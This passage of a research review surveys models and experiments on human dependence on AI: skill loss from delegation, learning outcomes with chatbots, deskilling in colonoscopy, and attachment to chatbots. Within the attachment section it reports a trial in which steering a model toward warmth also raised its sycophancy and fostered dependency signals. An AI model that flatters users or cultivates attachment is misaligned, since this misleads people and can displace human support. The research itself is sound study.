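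Lambiotte's most useful result is that the speeds of forgetting and relearning have different effects. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the point of return from 0.32 to 0.49, so the population goes back more readily. Changing the speed of forgetting doesn't move the point of return, but it does affect how easily the population tips into dependence in the first place. With $b$ at 0.6 and skills that have had time to adjust, the population tips when more than 71% of people use AI if they forget half as fast as they relearn. If they forget twice as fast as they relearn, the threshold is only 48%. A training scheme for people who want to give up AI therefore has a different effect from a product that slows the loss of skill, and a society might want both.

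A temporary increase in the benefit of AI can also have a lasting effect. In one set of simulations, where people occasionally switch at random, Lambiotte doubled the benefit from 0.6 to 1.2 for a limited time. When the increase lasted 15 units of time, the population always went back to its old habits, but when it lasted 17, the population never did within the simulated period. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months. A company could in principle produce the same effect with a period of low prices, though Lambiotte has not fitted these figures to any real population.

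Populations with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states. Lambiotte started several populations with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. They returned to independent work when non-users held most of the skill, but ended up with everyone using AI when AI users held most of it. A non-user's skill had about three times as much effect on the outcome as an AI user's, because an AI user's skill keeps eroding until they stop using AI.

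A tipping point is a point at which a small change moves a system into a different lasting state. A system has hysteresis when the tipping point on the way up differs from the one on the way back. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) find hysteresis in a similar population model in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*. In their example, adoption jumps when the benefit of AI rises past about 0.93, and collapses only when the benefit falls below about 0.33.

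The model also assumes that AI-assisted work becomes less distinctive as more people use the same tools, so each user gains less from it. If this effect is strong enough, the two stable states disappear and the population settles into a mix of people who use AI and people who don't. More varied AI output, which most people would welcome, weakens this effect and can therefore make widespread dependence harder to reverse.

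### When AI raises people's abilities

In Huang and Vishnoi's main model, Ana and everyone else would have learned faster without AI, because the equations include no way for AI to teach people. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) allows effects in both directions. It tracks two abilities that support each other, on a scale like that of an IQ test: fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they build up through learning.

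Suppose AI weakens a person's reasoning directly but also helps her turn reasoning into knowledge, as a good tutor might. Jolakoski and colleagues measure both effects relative to their model of normal ageing. If the help is smaller than the harm, both abilities end up lower than they would have been without AI. If the help is between 1 and 1.89 times the harm, her knowledge rises while her reasoning falls. Above 1.89 times, the extra knowledge supports her reasoning so well that both improve. With the harm set at 0.5, for example, her reasoning and knowledge change as follows:

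| Strength of the help | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.8 points | −4.1 points |
| 0.70 | −2.1 points | +3.4 points |
| 1.20 | +2.3 points | +12.2 points |

Jolakoski and colleagues chose the model's numbers to produce a plausible path from age 20 to age 60, so the figure of 1.89 is weak evidence about real people. The pattern is more informative because it suggests that a test of knowledge alone could show a clear gain from AI while the person's reasoning was getting worse.

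This model also has a tipping point. If AI sufficiently weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, the stable level of ability disappears. As a person approaches that point, she recovers from small setbacks more and more slowly, which might serve as a warning sign. Jolakoski and colleagues say the model would need to include random variation and differences between people before anyone could use this sign in practice.

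Their model is less useful for understanding dependence because it leaves out people's decisions about how much to use AI. The effects grow as the AI becomes more capable relative to the person, regardless of her habits. Huang and Vishnoi model the choice to delegate but leave out most of the ways AI can teach, so neither model covers the whole loop.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Huang and Vishnoi changed their assumptions one at a time to see whether the two outcomes still occurred. In one version, people learn from the AI's answers while delegating. If this learning is as strong as forgetting, a person who delegates everything settles at half the AI's skill instead of at zero, so the trap is less severe but remains. In this version, anyone more skilled than the AI also declines towards its level, which seems too pessimistic, since an expert can learn something from spotting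 bad work.

In another version of the model, a person has two skills that decay at different speeds. The same two outcomes appear, and the slower-fading skill stays higher as both decline. But each task is still done entirely by the person or entirely by the AI, and the person practises only on tasks done alone. A programmer who reads and corrects the AI's code also gets some practice, as does the tenant who writes her own letter and asks the chatbot for objections. Huang and Vishnoi leave this kind of reviewing and repairing to future work. This omission may be the model's biggest departure from real use, since people usually lead their conversations with chatbots and rework what they get.

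The assumption that people don't look ahead is easier to relax. Suppose Ben adds a small penalty to every task he delegates, for the practice he misses. If the penalty is 0.11, he treats the AI's error as 0.36 instead of 0.25, which is the same as treating its skill as 0.4. The boundary at his starting skill then rises to 43%, and his 30% is well below it. A little foresight is therefore enough to change where he ends up, but he has to apply it from the start, and the boundary leaves less room for it as he loses skill.

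Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted the model to real behaviour. They use four rows of invented data to show how to estimate its quantities, and they describe the model as a guide to the general pattern. They chose the exact form of the equations partly to make the mathematics manageable.

Park and colleagues use real data, but their evidence for a feedback loop is weak. They took the loss of skill reported in four fields, including medicine and aviation, and chose a speed of forgetting to match each one. As they acknowledge, a match was guaranteed because they could adjust the equation to fit each number separately. They also fitted the equation to 102 average mathematics scores from school tests in 15 countries. The fit is close, but they used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation and treated it as an input to the equation. The fit therefore doesn't test whether falling skill makes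 people delegate more, which is the half of the loop that creates the trap. Many other things that affect school results also changed between 2003 and 2022.

### Does low skill matter if the AI is better?

Ben's work ends up as good as the AI's, which is better than he could do when he started. Huang and Vishnoi count his path as a loss because practice would eventually have raised his skill to 1, while the AI's stays at 0.5. But for many tasks, the AI is better than most people could ever become, however much they practiced. AI systems now outperform almost everyone at a good deal of mathematics and programming.

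If the AI's skill is 1, the model predicts that everyone who delegates at all ends up delegating everything, and that their work is faultless. A person might reasonably be happy with that, as most people are with calculators, and spend the saved time on something they prefer. The equations don't include the value of free time, or any penalty for being unskilled other than worse work.

So the argument against low skill has to come from outside the equations. Ben can no longer judge the AI's work, and he would struggle to stop using it if the price went up. These weaknesses matter more for some tasks than for others. A hospital needs doctors who can keep working when the computers fail, but few people need to be able to write a birthday poem without help.

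Keeping people's skills may not improve the work they do with AI. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, simulated people working with AI and found that the pair never beat the better of the two working alone, even with skill loss removed from the model. The pair did better only after the researchers added a term that let the person's skill contribute to the joint result. A company that asks its programmers to practise without AI, but gives them no chance to change the AI's code, gets little from their skill except a backup for when the AI fails.

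### What would count against the model

Short experiments that measure people's skill after AI help can show that Ben's skill might fall, but they can't show whether he would then delegate more, or whether Ana would respond differently. Testing this would require following people long enough to see both how their skill changes and how they respond. Di Santi and Florida propose regular "AI-off" tests, which measure how fast a person's unaided performance is rising or falling. Huang and Vishnoi add that researchers should choose the test tasks at random. If people choose which tasks to do alone, they will probably keep the easy ones and look more skilled than they are.

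Huang and Vishnoi name three results that would challenge their account:

- People's starting positions relative to the boundary don't predict how well they later work alone.
- Among people with the same initial skill, early reliance on AI makes no difference to later skill.
- The boundary doesn't move as predicted when the AI improves.

Stable partial delegation would also be evidence against the main model, in which everyone eventually delegates either everything or nothing. If many people delegate, say, 40% of similar tasks for years, with steady skill and no rule holding them to that share, then something the equations leave out must be keeping it stable. They may enjoy doing some of the work, or learn from checking the rest. Researchers would have to look at one type of task at a time, because a programmer who delegates all her testing and none of her design work would look like a partial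 delegator overall.

The most direct test would randomly assign trainees of equal skill to get AI access either from the first day or after a few months of practice. If the model is right, later access will lead some trainees to end up like Ana instead of Ben, and the groups will still differ long after everyone has the same tool. If the groups converge, the order in which people learn and delegate matters much less than the equations imply.

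## Experiments on skill and effort after AI help

Researchers usually study how AI help affects people's own abilities by letting some people work with an AI system, taking it away, and comparing them with people who never had it. These experiments test the second step of the dependence loop, in which people practise less and their skills suffer. The shortest took about 15 minutes and the longest several months, and their results differ a good deal.

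### Fractions and reading after the chatbot disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first experiment, everyone got 15 fraction problems, and some people could use GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

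The second experiment repeated this with better controls. The third used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. One group had AI for the first five questions, and everyone answered the last three alone.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
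| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI did worse alone in all three experiments, but the first one probably exaggerates the gap. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could meet that requirement by copying answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a pretest that everyone took without AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The third experiment, on reading, also used a pretest, and its gap was 13 points.

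The evidence that people gave up more easily is weaker. Participants received a flat fee and could skip a problem without penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence. But the difference in skipping was not significant in the second experiment, which was the largest. People may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI. In the later experiments the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but few people would miss it because it held only general test tips or solutions they had already seen.

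How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The 37 people who had access but reported not using it solved 89%. These groups did about equally well on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems, so it was a weak measure of skill. People who ask for answers may also care less about the task to begin with.

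The experiments also don't show that anyone lost an ability they already had. The final fraction problems were harder than the pretest, but people without AI solved about the same share of both, presumably because they had practised in between. People who had asked for answers did 11 points worse, so copying probably kept them from improving. Nobody tested them again later, so the effect may have lasted hours or months.

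### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 people with at least a year's experience of the programming language Python. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write the full solution, but they were not significantly faster on average. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research.

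The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and explaining errors. People without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for people with AI, and had to resolve them on their own, which probably taught them a good deal. The people who relied on the assistant therefore also learned less about how to check its code.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

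| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
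| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The first three ways of using the assistant preserved learning, but only the two people in the top row did much better than the group without AI. People who pasted the assistant's code and people who typed it out by hand got similar quiz scores, so typing the code seems to matter less than trying to understand it. These groups are tiny, though, and people chose how to use the assistant. A more curious programmer may both ask for explanations and remember more.

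Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them all the same fee, so they had little reason to learn Trio. A programmer who needed Trio for her job next week might have asked more questions. On the other hand, AI agents that complete whole coding tasks leave people less to do than a chatbot does, and Shen and Tamkin expect these agents to harm learning more.

In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for cheating. Without such checks, an online experiment may compare two groups that both used AI.

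### School mathematics with two kinds of chatbot

A trial at a Turkish high school gives better evidence that the kind of help matters, because the researchers decided what help each group received. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, compared three groups of students, nearly 1,000 in total. One group practised mathematics with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. The trial ran in autumn 2023 and included four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

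Both chatbots improved students' practice scores, GPT Base by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. But on a later exam without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had only had textbooks. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, but its advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have badly overestimated how much her students were learning.

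Few experiments follow people for longer. Fan's review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by André Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. This suggests that a loss can last for weeks, at least for material that people first learned with a chatbot.

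*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looks for such losses in records from an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. In later supervised tests, they remembered less about these problems than about ones that were harder for AI. But in unsupervised tests, their odds of answering the AI-easy problems correctly rose by 85% relative to the harder ones. The most natural explanation is that students used AI during the unsupervised tests. Because the results are observational, they are weaker evidence than a trial would provide about why students remembered less.

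### Essays and brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is one of the most widely reported studies in this field and one of the smallest. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, and recorded their brain activity using electroencephalography (EEG). People using ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and most of them struggled to quote from the essay they had just written.

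Only 18 people returned for a final session, too few to show a lasting effect. In that session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had worked unaided wrote with it. Weaker brain connectivity during the earlier sessions may only mean that people do less mental work while a chatbot writes for them, which is not evidence of brain damage. Fan describes another essay experiment, with 117 people, in which ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to how much the writers learned.

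### Trials in which people learned more with AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that ordinary ChatGPT can help people learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later, it was still 3.9 points ahead, though chance could more easily explain this smaller gap (p = 0.068).

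Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, so some of their initial gain may have come from cheating. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain. They found no rule-breaking a week later.

The most likely reason that these students learned more while the programmers learned less is that the two groups had different goals. The students knew they were there to learn, their pay depended partly on their results, and they had little to gain by finishing early. They spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. The programmers were told to hurry. Contractor and Reyes warn that in ordinary coursework, students may spend the time they save on something else. They cite research on Chinese secondary students in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Those who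 took as long as classmates without AI scored just as well.

Even in this trial, the gains seem to have depended on how students used AI. About 9% of those who used it, or six or seven students, had it do the work for them. Graders rated their first essays far above those of the group without AI, but when these students had to write alone a week later, the advantage had disappeared. The group is too small to prove much, but its results resemble those of the programmers who had AI write all their code.

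Students who hadn't been allowed AI thought it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect. Students who believe this have little reason to limit their use of AI when they study.

Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other experiments that tested people without AI after they had learned with it. On average, access to AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Many of these experiments used chatbots adapted for teaching, so the average may not apply to ordinary ChatGPT. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI help generally harms learning.

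In six experiments, everyone had the same AI tool, but researchers steered some people towards using it to learn, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. The steering raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four experiments and had no clear effect in the other two. Because researchers controlled the steering, these results are better evidence than comparisons between people who chose to ask for hints and people who chose to ask for answers.

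*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which students at ten Taipei high schools took a five-month Python course. All of them had a chatbot that held back answers until they had made a substantial effort. For half of them, an algorithm also chose the difficulty of each new problem, partly by analysing their chatbot conversations and their attempts at earlier problems. Among the 770 students analysed, this half scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others on a written exam without AI.

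Chung and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to students engaging more with the practice problems, so more use of a product can accompany more learning. But both groups had the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether students learned more than they would have without AI.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the education company Eedi, also had no group that worked without help. It compared human tutors with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, among 165 students at five British secondary schools. Students working with LearnLM did at least as well as those working with human tutors on every measure of learning. But human tutors checked each of the model's messages and rewrote any they wouldn't have sent themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how students would do with an unsupervised chatbot.

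Some evidence of learning also comes from the workplace. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to recognise what was worth copying.

### Doctors who already had the skill

Most of these studies test whether people learn something new. To show deskilling, researchers need to follow people who are already good at a task. The best-known attempt concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen as the doctor works. An important measure of a doctor's performance is how often they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

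*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures. In the three months afterwards, when they routinely used AI for other patients, the rate was 22.4%.

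A fall of that size could matter to patients. But the doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and the patients or the time of year may explain some of the difference. The review's search found no other direct evidence on whether doctors' unaided performance changes after they use AI.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

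| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but they didn't clearly keep this gain.

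The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who expect software to point out polyps may search the screen less carefully, then recover the habit once the software is gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary and cite research in which doctors' eyes moved less when they had AI. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive but had not forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. Lost attention would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but it would still be dangerous for a patient whose doctor had no AI that day.

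The Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest lasting loss. For experienced doctors, its results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. A lasting loss as large as the Polish study's central estimate, a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, looks unlikely, although the two studies measured different things. The Norwegian trial also did not count smaller polyps, and its less experienced doctors kept gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some deskilling. In another study that Pedersen and colleagues cite, detection without AI did not decline over three years.

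### Does losing a skill make people rely on AI more?

Experiments support the second step of the loop in the short term. When AI supplies the answers, people can practise less and do worse alone afterwards, sometimes weeks later. There is much less evidence that experienced people lose skills over months or years. Fan points out that AI companies have records of millions of conversations but don't know what their users can do alone. Experiments that measure this rarely involve more than about 1,000 people. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a population.

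For the loop to occur, people whose skills have weakened must also turn to AI more often. None of these studies shows this, and most of the experiments end before people can choose to use AI again.

Liu and colleagues suggest that once someone is used to getting an answer in seconds, doing the work alone may feel slower and harder, so she is more likely to ask AI next time. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. It could also happen without any loss of skill, since an expert might find unaided work tedious too.

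Some evidence suggests that people with less skill rely on AI more. Shen and Tamkin cite a semester-long study in which students who were worse at programming were more likely to ask AI for help. But these students may have been weaker from the start, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone's skill declines. In Shen and Tamkin's own experiment, four people began by asking the AI questions and ended by having it write all the code. Their reliance grew within 35 minutes, before they had developed any skill with Trio that they could lose.

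Experience with AI can also make people more careful. In the theoretical paper *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, Ru (2026) argues that each use of AI affects how a person approaches the next similar task. After a serious error, for example, someone may use AI just as often but start checking its sources. Ru discusses a survey that questioned people three times about handing mental work to AI, but the survey relied on self-reports and could show only associations.

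Researchers could test whether low skill makes people rely on AI by adding a stage to the fraction experiments. After the final problems, they could teach fractions to some of the people who had used AI until they did as well as the group that never had it. They could then offer everyone AI at a small price per answer. People who had used AI before might buy more answers simply because they knew it worked, so the researchers would need to compare those they had taught with the other past users. If the people they had taught bought fewer answers, low skill would be one cause of reliance.

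## Attachment and the wish to return

Studies of attachment come closer than experiments on skill to showing whether people return to AI by choice. Researchers ask people whether they miss a chatbot and would confide in it again, and some observe what people do when it is gone. These studies are the main evidence on the third step of the dependence loop, in which a person becomes more likely to turn to the product the next time they need something.

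### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but either can occur without the other. In the 1980s the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The rats would starve beside a bowl of food, but when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, they still made the facial movements that go with pleasure, which suggests that they still liked sugar even though they had stopped wanting it. In addiction, wanting can persist after liking fades, as when a gambler feels driven to play a slot machine long after it has stopped being fun.

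A company that counts return visits is measuring something close to wanting. If a chatbot can raise wanting while liking falls, return visits are weak evidence that people enjoy it, and even weaker evidence that it benefits them. More visits would be a fair sign of greater enjoyment if wanting always followed liking.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this split in people who talked to a chatbot for a month (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They wanted to vary how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, as a pharmacologist varies a dose. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, confides in the user and shows interest in their bond.

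They controlled this with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer of the model:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the original list, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ (lambda) is the dose. Kirk and colleagues trained $v$ on about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a formal one, so that adding the vector made the model friendlier and subtracting it made it colder. They applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five doses from −1 to +1, with zero leaving the model unchanged.

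A written instruction to "be warm" would have been simpler than steering, but users can weaken its effect by asking the model to behave differently. In simulated tests with steering slightly stronger than in the trial, such requests barely changed the steered model's behavior but shifted models with written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale.

The steering also raised the model's sycophancy on a standard test, from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. People who got a warmer chatbot therefore probably got a more flattering one too, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and flattery.

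In the main trial, 2,028 adults representative of the UK population signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a dose, a topic type (personal and emotional matters or UK policy), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. The table compares models with positive doses, which sought a relationship, and models with negative doses, which avoided one. All ratings are on 100-point scales.

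| What people rated | Average lead of relationship-seeking models | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | No clear change |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points | Rose with every dose, and faster with higher ones |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points | Fell with every dose, and faster with higher ones |
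| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points | Asked only at the start and end |

The relationship-seeking models lost less appeal than the drop in their lead from 11 points to 4 suggests. Their ratings fell by only 0.17 points a session. Slightly more than half of the drop came from people warming to the formal models, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points a session. At the end of the month, people still found the relationship-seeking models more engaging.

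The human raters who supply preference data for training chatbots usually judge a reply on first impression, when friendliness has its greatest advantage. A company that trains on these ratings will overestimate how much people will enjoy the same friendliness after twenty conversations.

### Did people want it more?

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking people each week whether they felt sad that their conversations with the AI were finished. This sadness is only a proxy for the drive to return, and most of its rise came in the fourth week, when the conversations ended for good instead of resuming on Monday. Some of the rise may have been about the end of the paid study, which 93% of participants said they had enjoyed. But the study ended for everyone, so this can't explain why people with relationship-seeking models were sadder than people with formal ones.

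Kirk and colleagues also tested whether participants would spend extra time, without extra pay, saying goodbye to the AI. They told people that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately. Forty-four percent chose to say goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after a single session. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to the month or the single session, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

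The goodbyes give less support to the idea that warmth creates attachment. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models than to formal ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest model. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to that model felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% at other doses. Some may have said goodbye out of politeness, or as a last attempt to get a friendly reply.

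To see whether liking and wanting came apart within individuals, Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking and sadness rose or fell over the month:

| Liking | Sadness at parting | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

The study describes the 23% whose liking fell while their sadness rose as showing signals of dependency formation. That is a strong description for a group defined only by the direction of change, since someone whose scores barely moved could land in any of the groups. The comparison between doses is more informative. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking model instead of a formal one, about one more person showed this pattern. When the comparison was between discussing emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model and discussing politics with a formal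 one, it was one more person for every 11.

People who felt sadder at parting also expected to seek more AI companionship, which is consistent with the dependence loop. But the researchers paid participants to come back each weekday, so the trial couldn't show who would have returned unpaid. After the earlier three-week companion trial, when people were free to do as they liked, few kept using the chatbot.

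### Why moderate warmth had the strongest effect

Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, the highest dose. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that says it had a childhood and expresses deep affection by the third conversation may put people off in a similar way.

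Companies that test their products on users could arrive at the moderate dose without intending to. Kirk and colleagues had another AI model score 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025, and the scores for relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of about +0.28, which is closer to the peak than to either extreme. Those models are now old, and the scores came from replies to test prompts, so they are weak evidence of how today's chatbots behave over a month.

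People clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but memory had no effect on how much they liked it and mostly none on their attachment. A month of short conversations may be too little for memory to matter much, and the effect might be different after two years of use.

### No lasting benefit from the warmer chatbot

Attachment is easier to defend if people become attached to something that does them good. Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than formal models did, but this benefit shrank over the month. Compared with formal models, they had no measurable effect, good or bad, on people's scores on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection.

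After a month of conversations with the AI, people who discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had a single session, the politics group was slightly better off and the feelings group was about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could have had elsewhere, rather than harming them directly. The finding applies to a general-purpose model with no training in therapy.

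### Preferring AI as a confidant

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial by MIT and OpenAI that also lasted four weeks. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

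The first version of the paper reported that voice and topic affected several of these outcomes. In a revised version, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects from the conditions they had assigned, but people who chose to use the chatbot more still had consistently worse outcomes. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were growing lonelier may have talked for longer. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without it.

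The same trial included a question that was not one of the four main outcomes. At the start and end, people said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report how the answers changed:

| Daily conversations | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | −10.3% | +11.6% |
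| Any topic | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal topics | Little change | Little change |

Shi and colleagues call this path dependence. A pleasant experience of support from AI raises a person's opinion of it, so she turns to it sooner next time and gives her friends fewer chances to help. They argue that people often first receive this support by accident. For example, someone might ask for help with a tense email, mention how angry she is with her colleague and get a sympathetic reply. This account fits the interviews described earlier with people who had drifted from practical tasks to personal ones.

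But the trial measured only the change in preference. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, what people say they would prefer may not match what they do. Someone might say they would confide in an AI but still call their sister or keep an appointment with their therapist. People who had just spent 28 days discussing personal matters with ChatGPT may also have had it in mind when they answered, or guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. The revised analysis found no significant effect of conversation type on how much people socialised, which is another reason for caution.

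The shift may also be reasonable. Some participants had probably never discussed anything personal with a chatbot, and found it better at this than they expected. A person who starts confiding in AI has gained an option. The worry is that she will gradually stop confiding in other people. Researchers would have to record whom she talks to over many months to find out whether this happens.

### Two weeks without AI

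Taking AI away from people who already use it shows more directly what it has displaced. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

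Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, two weeks without AI reduced their loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than one day without it did, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th.

The two-week group also saw people in person more often and reported more social interactions each day. On average, their socialising time did not rise significantly more than the other group's (p = 0.077), although the gap widened over the two weeks. They worked about as many hours as before, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much they got done.

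People's written answers suggest why this happened. About 8% said they had asked other people for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague, and 19% described seeking more contact in general. A tenant who asks a chatbot about her deposit, instead of a neighbour who got his back, misses a conversation as well as his advice. But 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives, and 9% said their interactions had become worse or were mixed.

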